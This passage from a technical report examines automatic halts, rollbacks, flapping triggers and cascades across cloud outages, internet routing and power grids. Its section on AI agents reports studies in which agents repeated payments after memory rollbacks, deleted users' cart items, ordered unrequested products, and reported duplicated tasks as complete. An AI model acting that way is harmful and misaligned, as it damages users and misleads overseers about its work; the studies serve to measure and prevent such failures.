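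The East Coast databases still held a few seconds of changes that had not reached the West Coast. By the time engineers were working out how to switch back, the West Coast had nearly 40 minutes of changes that the East Coast lacked. Restoring either side as it stood would have lost some users' work.

The engineers chose to keep the West Coast data and rebuild the East Coast databases from backups. GitHub made backups every four hours and tested restoring them at least daily, but it had never had to rebuild an entire group of databases this way. Moving and loading several terabytes took hours, and service was degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes. One of the busiest groups had 954 changes recorded only on the East Coast. Staff then had to determine which changes they could merge automatically and which they needed to discuss with users.

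Meanwhile, GitHub had paused the automatic notifications it sends to other companies' software. When it restarted them, about 200,000 had passed an internal expiry time, and the system dropped them. A halt can therefore lose queued work if that work expires before the system restarts.

The link had failed, and the failover software worked as configured. But a rule that waited one minute before acting would not have triggered a failover. In a longer outage, the wait would have added one minute of downtime, which is small compared with a day of repairs. GitHub instead stopped the software from moving the main databases to another region, because its East Coast applications could not tolerate the delay of reaching databases across the country.

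The same problem arises on a smaller scale whenever an agent shares files or settings with anyone else. *EvoUndo* (2026) tested it with 300 tasks in which a second, legitimate change followed a change to an agent's software. The aim was to undo only the first. Restoring a complete snapshot failed every time because it also erased the second change. The test's design guaranteed this result, so it shows that restoring the earlier state perfectly can be the wrong outcome, but not how often the problem occurs in practice. An automatic system can also cause trouble by overwriting a newer state with an older one, as with the outdated DNS plan in the AWS outage of October 2025.

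Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file. The first overwrote the file with the saved copy, which erased any work a colleague had added later. The second, more careful method restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third compared the versions and merged them, which preserved a colleague's changes to a separate paragraph. When the two sets of edits overlapped, it left the file unchanged so that someone could decide what to keep. The tests did not include people editing during the rollback, which would be harder to handle.

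### When the restoring mechanism fails

Google Cloud's *Google Compute Engine Incident #16007* (2016) describes how a failsafe meant to preserve a working network configuration began replacing it with a faulty one. Compute Engine rents out virtual computers, and other networks find them because Google announces their internet addresses from several sites. On 11 April 2016, engineers removed one unused block of addresses. The change had reached one configuration file but not yet a second, and the management software detected the mismatch. It was supposed to keep the last good configuration, but a previously unseen bug caused it to remove all of Compute Engine's address blocks from the new configuration and begin sending that to the network.

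Google had another safeguard, which tried each new configuration at a single site first. This test found that the configuration was unsafe, but a second bug kept the result from reaching the rollout software. As each site stopped announcing the addresses, the network redirected users to the remaining sites, which kept the service running but hid how serious the problem was. Engineers had been investigating for 53 minutes when the last site stopped announcing the addresses. Compute Engine then lost almost all incoming internet traffic in every region.

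The engineers ended the outage with a rollback of their own, reversing the latest configuration changes before they knew the cause. Traffic returned 18 minutes after it had stopped. The best argument for rollbacks is that they can end harm before anyone understands it. Conditions were also favourable here, because the previous configuration had worked that afternoon, Google still had it, and a list of network addresses doesn't accumulate users' work as GitHub's databases did.

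Software that handles emergencies rarely runs, so its bugs can stay hidden for a long time, and it may also be out of date. Google Cloud reports another incident, in which engineers replacing routers in a US data centre decided to go back to the old arrangement. Their rollback procedure worked only with the newer routers, and on the older ones it deleted the connections linking the data centre to Google's backbone network.

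After the 2016 outage, Google decided to compare its address announcements before and after every configuration change. It would make sense for software to run a similar check after any automatic rollback, comparing the restored state with the saved one before it reports success.

### An agent's memory, its workflow and the outside world

For an AI agent, "rollback" can mean three things. One is restoring its memory, which is the record of the conversation, the tool results and the plan that the language model reads before each step. This is easy because the record is text. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that software can always cut an agent's record back to an earlier point, but can only partly reverse the agent's effects on the world.

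A rollback can restore a half-finished workflow, such as a folder of edited files or a shopping cart with two of three items in it, if the software saved the earlier version and nobody else has changed it since. Once a payment, an email or a public post has gone out, no saved copy can reverse its effects, and only compensating actions are possible.

A rollback can cause harm when it restores an agent's memory but doesn't undo the agent's actions. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that a user asks to send $500 to Bob. The agent generates a unique reference number, sends the money and then crashes. The software restores its memory to a checkpoint from just before the payment. The agent now has no record of having paid, so it sends the money again with a new reference number. Because the number is new, the bank accepts the second payment as a separate one, and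 Bob receives $1,000 in total.

Zheng and colleagues reproduced this with a simulated bank that checked for repeated reference numbers. All ten trials with a restore led to a duplicate payment, compared with none of the ten without one. The experiment used one model and always put the checkpoint just before the payment, so it shows how the failure happens but not how often. An ordinary program would probably have sent an identical request after restarting, which the bank would have recognised as a repeat. A language model writes the request afresh each time, and small differences are enough to stop the bank from recognising it.

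A rollback can also bring back a permission that was already used. If a manager gives an agent a single-use approval and the agent uses it, restoring the agent's earlier memory makes the approval appear unused. In the same experiments, a service that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it a second time in both attempts, while a service that kept its own list of used approvals rejected every repeat.

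### How often agents do harm when they recover

Agents can repeat work even without a crash or restored memory. Many agents act by writing short blocks of code, and one block may add an item to a shopping cart, create a delivery address and place an order. If the third step fails, the first two have already taken effect. The agent then gets an error message, rewrites the block and runs it again, which can repeat the first two steps. If a trigger halts an agent between two steps, the agent may face much the same problem when it restarts.

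Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, measured how often this does harm. They used recorded runs from AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for tasks such as shopping, mail and payments, with databases behind them. In 13,988 runs, they found 1,897 blocks of code that failed after issuing at least one command to change something. In about 71 per cent of these cases, the agent rewrote the code and issued the same commands again.

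They then drew a random sample of 200 such cases and replayed each one from the recorded code. Each replay saved copies of the databases before the failed block, after it and at the end of the run. In 145 cases, the first two copies differed, which showed that the block had changed something before it failed. Comparing the second and third copies showed what the agent changed next. Two language models independently judged whether any of those later changes went against the user's request, and a researcher reviewed every case they labelled harmful.

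Of the 143 confirmed cases with a clear outcome, 30 (21 per cent) included a harmful recovery. Older models did worse than newer ones and produced most of the failed blocks in the full set. After adjusting for this, Trofimov and Novikov estimate the rate at 24.6 per cent, with an uncertainty range of 15.6 to 34.4 per cent.

In 20 of the 30 cases, the agent duplicated something, for example by creating a second copy of an address. In four, it destroyed something unrelated to the task, such as items already in the user's cart when it started. In the other six, it made a new change that was wrong, such as ordering a product the user hadn't asked for. The agents repaired none of this damage before the run ended.

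The estimate applies mostly to one simulated shopping app, which accounted for 136 of the 145 confirmed cases. One small open model, gpt-oss-20b, produced more than half of the cases with a clear outcome, and only nine of the 200 sampled cases involved models from 2026. Today's best models may therefore do considerably better. Some agents might also have ordered the wrong product even if nothing had failed, so the failed block may not have caused all the harm. Even so, these failures came from the agents' own code, whereas most other studies of recovery insert faults deliberately.

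Trofimov and Novikov tested an obvious safeguard against repeated calls: an alarm that fired when the agent's first block after a failure called a function that had already succeeded. The alarm was correct 91 per cent of the times it fired, and it caught 75 per cent of the duplications. But it caught only 41 per cent of all harm, because a wrong deletion or order may be the first call of its kind. Among the newer models, which duplicated calls less often, it caught just 15 per cent of the harm.

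### Idempotency keys

The standard protection against duplicates is an idempotency key, a unique label that the sender attaches to a request. The service carries out the request at most once, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the first result. An agent that isn't sure whether a payment went through can then safely resend it with the same key.

Without a key, the agent has to find out what happened, which is sometimes impossible. Suppose it sends a payment and gets no reply. The request may have been lost, it may still be on its way, or the payment may have gone through and only the reply was lost. If the agent checks the account, it will see a payment that has gone through, but if it sees nothing, it can't tell whether the request was lost or is still on its way.

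Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking before resending cannot rule out a duplicate request if there is no known limit on how late the original can take effect. An agent that always finishes the job within a time T when the original request is lost must resend it by time T. New records may take a further time, λ, to become visible. If the original takes effect later than T + λ after the missing reply, the agent will already have sent the second request, and no earlier check could have shown that the original would still take effect.

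Li also tested nine models on tasks involving six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. When only the reply was lost, the six strongest models created a duplicate in 0.5 per cent of runs, because they checked before trying again. When the original request was late, duplicates occurred in 56 per cent of runs. When the network delivered the same request twice, the figure was 74 per cent, and no error message signalled a problem. In 90 per cent of all runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that the task was complete.

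Waiting longer before checking worked well when the delay was short and predictable. When requests could take anywhere from 40 seconds to two hours, even an hour's wait left duplicates in 16 per cent of runs. Adding support for idempotency keys to every service was much more effective. In a comparison of four models, it cut duplicates from 28 to 4 per cent without changing the models or their instructions. In a closer look at late requests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or had changed the key when they retried.

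Trofimov and Novikov had less success when they asked a model to label its own operations. They replayed 17 of the AppWorld cases up to the failure, then let gpt-oss-20b continue. Six of the continuations did harm without labels, five with labels that the software enforced, and seven when the software also blocked any unlabelled change. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The labels worked when the model reused them, but after rewriting its code, the model usually gave the same operation a new label. When the software rejected a label because the details had changed, the model created another one.

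The two results are compatible because Li's agents mostly had to retry a single request, while the AppWorld agents had to recognise an old operation inside new code. The AppWorld pilot also used only one small model and one set of instructions, and a stronger model might have kept its labels more consistent. It is safer for the surrounding software to assign and remember the key, so that neither a rewritten request nor a restored memory can change it.

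The software still needs a way to recognise that two requests are the same operation, and one option is to compare their contents. Trofimov and Novikov calculated that this would have matched every harmful change in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries, but also about 250 changes that the tasks required. For example, an agent may have a good reason to add the same product again after emptying a cart. Matching also would not have fully prevented any of the six recoveries in which the agent made a wrong change for the first time.

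Keys can also expire. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which a service recognises a repeated key for 24 hours by default. If an agent halts on Friday evening and someone restarts it on Monday, the service may treat the old request as new.

### Compensating actions

In the 1980s, database researchers developed the "saga", which divides a long job into steps and pairs each step with a compensating action, such as a refund, that offsets it. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but cannot get a hire car, the software cancels the hotel and then the flight.

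*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends that any rule allowing an agent to change something outside its own system also specify a compensating action, meaning a way to offset that change. This is sensible, because otherwise an operator may learn only during a halt that a booking can't be cancelled. The paper acknowledges that some actions have no offset. The sender of an email, for example, can apologise for it but can't unsend it.

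Compensating for an action also leaves some of its effects in place. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, because the customer was still charged twice. The second charge might have emptied the customer's account and caused another payment to fail, and the refund would not reverse that failure. For the same reason, Waghmare and Sufi do not accept a refund or delete function as proof that an action is reversible. An operator has to consider what could happen before the refund arrives.

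The software must also know exactly which steps took effect, because refunding a payment that never went through creates a new error. The agents that emptied users' carts in AppWorld show how a careless clean-up can do more harm than the original error. A refund can also get lost or run twice, so it needs its own idempotency key. If other agents have already acted on the first agent's changes, their work may need compensation too. Holding back an agent's writes until a whole block of work has succeeded avoids some of these problems, but only for actions that can wait.

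### What current rollback tools restore

Most rollback tools for agents restore the agent's memory and sometimes its files. For example, *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that saves the agent's memory and working folder together before each decision. If the agent gets stuck, it can choose an earlier checkpoint, and the tool restores both and adds a short note about what the agent learned from the failed attempt. On 82 engineering tasks, agents with this tool completed more work than agents that carried on or started over.

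The tool can't reverse anything outside the working folder, such as a network request or a change in another company's service. It avoids repeating actions from before the checkpoint by restoring their results from a log. But a payment the agent sent after the checkpoint remains after the rollback. Whether the agent pays again depends on its own note, which might not mention the payment.

An agent that remembers too much may rely on a file it created even though the rollback has removed it. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps general lessons and a history of past attempts but leaves out claims about the current state. The method raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points. It is designed for tasks where the software can restore the whole environment. If a payment survives the rollback, the agent needs to remember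 that the payment still stands.

Commercial tools have similar gaps. Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 widely used agent frameworks and coding assistants and found user reports of repeated or leftover effects in all of them. None guaranteed that each action would take effect exactly once. Google warns in its agent kit documentation that the rewind function doesn't undo external effects. Users of the coding tool Cursor reported that undoing one agent's work also undid other agents' work.

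Some newer designs keep a record of external actions that survives the rollback. *ACRFence* proposes checking each request from a restored agent against such a record. If the agent requests the same payment again, the software returns the stored receipt without paying again. If the request differs in substance, such as by naming another recipient, the software blocks it until the agent explicitly starts a new line of work. Zheng and colleagues have not yet built this system, and it would rely on a language model to judge whether two requests mean the same thing. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes another tool, Crab, which also supplies stored responses so that a restored agent doesn't repeat finished work.

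Even an undo that appears exact may miss something. Waghmare and Sufi found that the documented way to undo a commit in Git, a system for tracking versions of code, did not restore everything if the commit had completed a merge. They also rated 536 tools that agents can use. In their draft ratings, 31 of the 203 tools that do more than read information were in the class for exact restoration, and 115 were in the least reversible class. One of the two researchers then reviewed a sample of 148 ratings, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and moved 67 to a less reversible class and six to a more reversible one.

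## Flapping: triggers that trip and reset over and over

A bad halt or rollback usually does harm once, but a trigger that resets itself can misfire every few minutes and may interrupt another piece of work each time. Engineers call this rapid tripping and resetting "flapping". The usual fixes make the trigger slower to reset, which can do more damage than the flapping if it keeps a healthy system switched off.

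### What produces flapping

The simplest cause is using the same limit for the trip and the reset. Suppose an AI agent does background work for a company, and a trigger halts it whenever more than 5 per cent of requests to the company's website fail. The agent restarts when the failure rate drops below 5 per cent. The agent isn't causing the failures, and the rate varies between 4.8 and 5.2 per cent. The table shows ten one-minute readings and what the agent does after each, first with the single limit and then with a separate reset limit of 3 per cent.

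| Minute | Error rate (%) | Trip and reset at 5% | Trip at 5%, reset at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | runs | runs |
| 2 | 5.1 | halted | halted |
| 3 | 4.9 | runs | halted |
| 4 | 5.2 | halted | halted |
| 5 | 4.9 | runs | halted |
| 6 | 5.1 | halted | halted |
| 7 | 4.8 | runs | halted |
| 8 | 5.2 | halted | halted |
| 9 | 4.9 | runs | halted |
| 10 | 5.1 | halted | halted |

When the trigger uses the same limit to trip and reset, it trips five times and resets four times in ten minutes. Using a separate reset limit reduces this to one trip. This separation is called hysteresis, and household thermostats use it to keep a boiler from switching on and off every few seconds.

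The website in this example may not have changed. If it handles 1,000 requests a minute and each has a 5 per cent chance of failing, chance will typically move the measured failure rate up or down by about 0.7 percentage points. Any trigger with a single limit close to the normal rate will flap because of this noise.

Flapping can also start because the action changes what the trigger measures. For example, a load balancer may stop sending requests to a server that is too overloaded to pass its health checks. The server then recovers at once and passes its checks, so the load balancer sends the requests back and overloads it again. Hysteresis doesn't help here, because an idle server's readings fall below any reset limit. Late readings make this worse. If the load figures are five minutes old, the server stays overloaded for five minutes before the trigger acts, then sits idle for five minutes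 before it gets requests again.

A trigger that cuts off calls to a failing service has a similar problem, because a service that receives no calls produces no errors. The software circuit breaker that Nygard popularised therefore sends a trial call before it closes. One successful call shows that the service can answer, but not that it can handle its full load.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

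On 20 October 2025, flapping health checks took working servers out of use at Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia. A separate fault had started the trouble the night before, and AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces how it led to the flapping. All times here are Pacific.

DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, which turns a name into the numerical addresses of machines. A program called the Planner regularly wrote a new plan listing the load balancers that DynamoDB's name should point to. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently applied these plans. Before starting on a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the last one applied.

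That evening one Enactor became unusually slow. While it worked through its list, the Planner produced many newer plans and a second Enactor applied the newest. The slow Enactor then reached DynamoDB's main address and, because its check was out of date, overwrote the new plan with its much older one. At the same time, the second Enactor was doing its routine clean-up of old plans and deleted the one that had just come back into use.

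At 11:48 p.m. this left DynamoDB's domain name with no IP addresses. It also left the records in a state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair them manually. They identified the cause at 12:38 a.m. and had restored all the DNS information by 2:25 a.m.

The recovery created a backlog in EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. EC2 keeps a short-lived record, called a lease, for each physical machine it manages, and it can't start a new virtual server on a machine without a lease. Renewing a lease requires DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring for more than two and a half hours, although virtual servers already running were unaffected. When DynamoDB returned, EC2's management software tried to renew the leases on a very large number of machines. The work took so long that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added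 another attempt to the queue.

AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting some of the management machines, which cleared the queues. By 5:28 a.m. every machine had a lease again. New virtual servers could start, but the system that sends them their network settings also had a backlog. From 6:21 a.m. the delays grew, and new servers ran without the network connections they needed.

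These delays caused the flapping. AWS's Network Load Balancer has a separate system that checks its machines and the servers behind them, and this system was bringing new servers into service before their network settings had fully arrived. Some checks failed even though the machines and servers were healthy, and the next check often succeeded. The system removed a machine from DNS after each failure and returned it after the next success. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m.

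This alternation increased the load on the checking system until it slowed down too. The late checks then triggered an automatic failover between zones, which are separate groups of data centres, and this withdrew still more capacity. Where the remaining servers could not carry the load, customers' connections failed. From 7:04 a.m., people phoning companies that used Amazon's call-centre service heard busy tones or error messages, or could not get through.

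At 9:36 a.m. engineers disabled automatic failover, which returned all the healthy machines to service. AWS says this resolved the connection errors, although it counts the disruption as lasting until 2:09 p.m., when engineers turned failover back on. Network settings did not reach new servers at normal speed until 10:36 a.m., so the errors ended an hour before the delays that had produced the false readings. This is good evidence that the automatic removals were by then causing most of the harm. Disabling failover was also risky, because for four and a half hours the load balancers could not have moved traffic automatically if a zone had really failed.

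A slower reset might not have helped much. A single successful check returned a machine to service. Requiring several in a row would have made machines switch in and out less often and reduced the load this caused, but it would also have kept healthy machines out for longer when capacity was already short. AWS instead planned to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed checks cause a failover between zones. It also disabled the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the original fault, and planned to test the lease recovery that had failed.

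### Route flap damping

In the 1990s, internet engineers developed a fix for flapping that later cut off working connections. The internet consists of many separate networks, whose routers announce to one another which blocks of addresses they can reach. When a faulty link repeatedly fails and recovers, the router beside it repeatedly withdraws and re-announces the same route. Each change spreads to other networks, where routers have to recalculate their own routes, and routers at the time had little computing power to spare.

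The cure, called route flap damping, makes a router ignore a route that changes too often. Mao, Govindan and colleagues (2002), in *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence*, describe how it works. The router keeps a penalty score for each route it hears about from each neighbour. Every change adds a fixed amount, and between changes the penalty decays:

p(t) = p(0) × e^(−λt), where λ = ln 2 / H

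Here H is the half-life, the time the penalty takes to fall by half. The router stops using the route when the penalty passes an upper limit, and uses it again when the penalty falls below a lower limit. On Cisco routers, the default half-life was 15 minutes, the upper limit was 2,000 and the lower limit was 750. A withdrawal added 1,000 to the penalty, and a change in a route's details, such as its path, added 500.

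A penalty of 3,000 falls to 1,500 after 15 minutes and to the lower limit of 750 after 30, so the router ignores the route for 30 minutes. In general, the wait is H × log₂(penalty / lower limit), where H is the half-life, up to a maximum of an hour. A route that fails three times at two-minute intervals reaches a penalty of about 2,740 rather than 3,000, because the earlier penalties have decayed a little, and stays out of use for about 28 minutes. The method combines hysteresis with a delay that grows with each further change.

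Mao and colleagues found that a route could receive this penalty after failing only once. When a destination becomes unreachable, the news reaches the surrounding routers at different times. A router that loses its direct route tries one through a neighbour, which may depend on the same dead link. It announces that route and, when that fails too, tries a longer one.

In one of their examples, five routers all connect to each other, and a sixth can reach the destination only through one of the five. The destination's link fails once. The sixth router receives three alternative routes that don't work, each adding 500 to the penalty, and then a withdrawal, which adds 1,000. The total, just under 2,500, exceeds Cisco's limit. When the link comes back, the sixth router ignores the working route until the penalty falls to 750. By the formula, falling from 2,500 to 750 takes about 26 minutes.

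The researchers reproduced the effect on real Cisco and Juniper routers. They also simulated larger networks in which a route disappeared once and returned 500 seconds later. Every router could use the route within 30 seconds of its return without damping, but with damping some went without it for up to an hour. Fully connected networks are an extreme case, but recordings of real routing traffic showed that one failure often set off enough changes to cause long delays.

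Damping wrongly treated every message about a route as a sign of instability, although many of the messages came from the same failure. Mao and colleagues proposed ignoring a run of changes in which each new route is worse than the last, a pattern typical after a single failure. This removed the problem in every network layout they studied.

Network operators took a simpler way out. RIPE, a forum for European operators, warned in 2006 that common settings could do more harm than good, and many operators turned damping off. Pelsser, Bush and colleagues (2014), in *Making Route Flap Damping Usable*, recommended bringing it back with a much higher upper limit, at least 6,000 or, for cautious operators, 12,000. They based this on a week of measurements in 2010:

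| Upper limit | Address blocks suppressed | Reduction in routing messages |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 13.2% | 47% |
| 6,000 | 1.3% | 19% |
| 12,000 | 0.2% | 11% |

Raising the limit from 2,000 to 6,000 left nine-tenths of the previously suppressed address blocks unsuppressed, but gave up more than half of the reduction in messages. That seems worthwhile, because an extra message makes only a little more work for a router, while suppressing a route can cut off a whole site. A high limit is still useful because, in the same measurements, 3 per cent of address blocks produced 36 per cent of the messages.

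Pelsser and colleagues also advised manufacturers to keep their default settings, to avoid disrupting networks that relied on them. An operator who turns on damping without changing the defaults can therefore still get the old, harmful limit.

### Data centres that left the grid together

A much cruder counter disconnected a large group of data centres in Northern Virginia from the power grid on 10 July 2024. At about 7 p.m., a lightning arrester, which protects a power line from surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a short circuit. Relays cleared it in 42 milliseconds. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes what happened during the attempted reconnection.

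The line was set to reclose automatically three times at each end. The fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another short circuit. The first attempt happened at both ends at once and the later ones were staggered, for a total of six faults in 82 seconds. The relays cleared all six correctly. After the last attempt, the lockout rule blocked further automatic resets and the line stayed off.

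During each fault, the voltage nearby dropped to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal for up to 66 milliseconds. Data centres have batteries to cover these dips, and many switch back to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But some also counted the dips. After a set number, typically three within a minute, they switched to their backup supply and stayed on it until somebody reconnected them by hand.

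At the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid and did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 megawatts, all from data centres, and the power companies' equipment disconnected none of it. The loss raised the voltage to 7 per cent above normal, and grid operators had to switch equipment off to bring it down. The frequency also rose, from 60 to 60.047 hertz. Neither change was dangerous this time, but NERC warned that the risk would grow with the size of the data centres.

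Two lockouts fired within a minute and a half of each other that evening, and only the power line's was useful, because the line's fault was permanent. The data centres' lockout was meant for an unstable grid, but the dips stopped once the line was off, and the sites stayed on backup power long afterwards. As with route damping, the counters had recorded each effect of a single failure as a new failure.

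If each round of reclosing had come more than a minute after the last, no minute would have contained more than two dips, and a counter set to three would not have fired. But longer intervals would also have prolonged the interruption whenever a fault was temporary and the line needed a second or third attempt. NERC recommended that grid companies consider the effect on data centres when they set these intervals.

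Each owner had a sensible reason for the counter. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, an electrical engineer who designs data centre power systems explains that switching to batteries costs almost nothing, while losing a rack of computers is very expensive. The engineer blames a lack of coordination between the two protection schemes and wants owners to retire counters that keep a site off the grid for hours, and grid companies, in return, to publish the reclosing sequences of the lines that supply data centres.

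Removing the counters would not solve the whole problem. On 22 July 2026, data centres drawing about 3,800 megawatts disconnected from the same part of the grid after a single fault, which relays again cleared correctly. A three-dip counter cannot explain a loss after one dip. According to PJM, which runs the grid in that region, the first disconnections raised the voltage enough to make a second group disconnect. PJM's staff think the data centres are too sensitive to changes in voltage.

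By then NERC had issued a formal alert. Its board approved the alert in April 2026 because, according to the minutes in NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026), data centres and similar users had disconnected unexpectedly many times since 2022, and planning studies had not predicted the losses. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), published on 4 May, lists seven actions for grid companies. They include collecting the settings of data centres' backup systems, finding out when each site would reconnect, and working with owners so that sites stay connected through ordinary faults. Companies had to report their progress by 3 August, but the alert did not oblige them to take the actions.

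Binding rules are coming. Walton (2026) reports in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the first proposed standards would cover sites of 50 megawatts or more on lines of at least 100 kilovolts. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to the federal regulator in November. PJM's proposal is meant to keep data centres connected during disturbances, and PJM expects NERC to set its own minimum requirements for this in 2027.

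### What each remedy costs

Hysteresis is the simplest remedy, but the designer has to know how the signal normally behaves. In the website example, a reset limit of 4.7 per cent would have been enough to stop the flapping. A limit of 4.9 per cent would be too high, because the readings sometimes fall to 4.8 per cent. A limit of 3 per cent leaves more room for noise, but if the site's normal error rate is 3.5 per cent, the trigger will trip once and never reset by itself.

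Designers can add a minimum wait before the trip or before the reset. Waiting before the trip reduced false trips in the defibrillator trial, but an AI agent could do the damage during the wait, since it can delete a database in much less than 30 seconds. Waiting before the reset doesn't delay the halt, but it keeps a healthy system idle after a false trip.

By default, an internet router also waits after announcing a route, holding back further changes to it for 30 seconds and then sending only the latest. When Mao and colleagues cut this wait to five seconds in their simulations, the routers sent many more messages, built up larger penalties and suppressed working routes for longer. A short wait can therefore lengthen an outage if another trigger counts the messages. The longer wait can delay news of a real change by up to 30 seconds at each router.

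With a growing delay, the trigger waits longer after each failed attempt to reset. Suppose it tests a broken service after 30 seconds, then after another minute, then after two more, doubling the wait each time. It makes six tests in the first hour, while a trigger with a fixed 30-second wait makes 120. This sends much less traffic to the broken service. But the service may recover just after a failed test and stay cut off until the next one. Since each wait is about as long as all the earlier waits together, doubling can make an outage last up to about twice as long as necessary. Many designers therefore set a maximum wait, as router manufacturers did with their one-hour limit on suppression.

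A lockout stops automatic resets after a set number of trips. It is the only one of these remedies certain to end the flapping, and it suits faults that will not clear by themselves. But a lockout that fires wrongly lasts until someone with the authority to lift it is available, which may take hours. The lockout should therefore count only separate failures. Treating trips within a few seconds of each other as one would have kept the first two dips in Virginia from counting twice. However, it would also delay the response to something that really does fail several times in a few seconds.

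The number of trips allowed before lockout should depend on what damage a reset can do. A load balancer can usually return a server to service and remove it again with little harm. Restarting an agent is riskier because the agent may repeat a payment. An agent that can spend money or delete data should therefore lock out after fewer trips than a server.

An operator can combine the remedies. For the agent in the website example, the trigger might trip above 5 per cent, reset only after the rate has stayed below 4 per cent for five minutes, double that wait after a second trip, and lock out after a third trip within an hour. On the ten readings in the table, it would halt the agent once. If the rate then settled at 4.5 per cent, the agent would stay halted, but the lockout would never fire because the trigger would not trip again. So the operator also needs an alert for a halt that has gone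 on too long.

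## Cascades: how one trip causes the next

In a cascade, a trip on one device creates the conditions for a trip on another. Only the first trip needs an outside cause. A cascade therefore differs from flapping, which can be confined to a single device, and from a pause in which many units stop together because of a shared outside cause.

### A model with ten units

Suppose ten units, such as power lines or servers, share a load equally. Each carries 85 and has a trigger that disconnects it if its load goes above 95. If one unit trips, the other nine take over its share and carry 94.4 each, just below the limit. If a second unit trips, the remaining eight have to carry 106 each, so they all disconnect. Two false trips can therefore stop all ten units, even though none was faulty.

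More generally, if n units each carry a load L and k of them trip, each of the others carries nL / (n − k). They stay within a limit C as long as:

k ≤ n × (1 − L/C)

With a limit of 95 and a load of 70, the right-hand side is 2.6, so the group survives two trips. At a load of 85 it is 1.05, and the group survives one. At a load of 86 it is 0.95, and a single trip brings down the whole group, even though an operator watching the units would see almost no difference between 85 and 86.

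Grid operators try to keep enough spare capacity to avoid this. Under their usual planning rule, N-1, the loss of any one line or generator must leave everything else within its limits. The rule does not cover a second loss before operators have time to adjust. *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), a report from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes such a case. A broken wire tripped a 400-kilovolt line. A couple of minutes later, generation in one area fell unexpectedly, and the overloads on other lines began to grow.

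A cascade can leave no time to adjust. *August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official report on a 2003 blackout, also describes how a 1965 blackout began. Five lines carried power from a generating plant in Ontario towards Toronto. A relay disconnected one of them because the line's load had exceeded the relay's setting of 375 megawatts, which the operating staff didn't know about. The power shifted to the other four lines, which all tripped within 2.5 seconds. The disturbance spread through much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario and affected 30 million people.

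Each of these trips can be right for the part it protects. A line that carries 106 when its limit is 95 may overheat or sag into a tree, and disconnecting it prevents that. But the relay can only disconnect its own line, and the load then shifts to the others. In the model, the eight remaining units can carry 760 of the total load of 850. If someone cut demand by 90, about 11 per cent, all eight could keep running, but the triggers cut off the whole 850.

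Disconnecting some customers early can contain a cascade, as two days in July 1996 show. On 2 July, a line in Idaho sagged into a tree and tripped, and a relay wrongly tripped a parallel line. Two generators then tripped as well. The western grid held for 23 seconds until another relay disconnected a line between Montana and Idaho, and 2 million people lost power. Similar conditions arose the next day, but an operator disconnected some customers by hand as the voltage began to fall, which contained the disturbance, according to the Task Force.

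### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025, a cascade cut power to all of mainland Spain and Portugal, home to more than 50 million people. It spread through rising voltage rather than overloaded lines. ENTSO-E set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to investigate, and the panel published its final report in March 2026.

Reactive power is power that moves back and forth between the grid and the equipment connected to it without doing useful work. Equipment that supplies reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Many Spanish solar and wind plants were absorbing reactive power that day. When high voltage caused a plant to disconnect, it stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and other plants disconnected.

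The times below come from the panel's press briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), and from *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Power Magazine's detailed account of the full report.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Power flows oscillate twice. Operators cut exports and reconnect lines, which calms the oscillations but raises the voltage. |
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 megawatts. |
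| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 megawatts of generation. |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, with 727 megawatts. |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 megawatts disconnects across five provinces. |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid. |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip. |
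| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, trips. |

The voltage was already rising before the first large trip. Most Spanish renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate that at a typical setting, a 500-megawatt drop in output would have removed about 100 megavars of reactive power absorption. The Granada trip removed another 165 megavars. Other equipment could have absorbed more, but operators had to switch it on by hand. At 12:32 only about 58 per cent of that capacity was connected, partly because operators had disconnected some of it when the voltage dipped during the oscillations.

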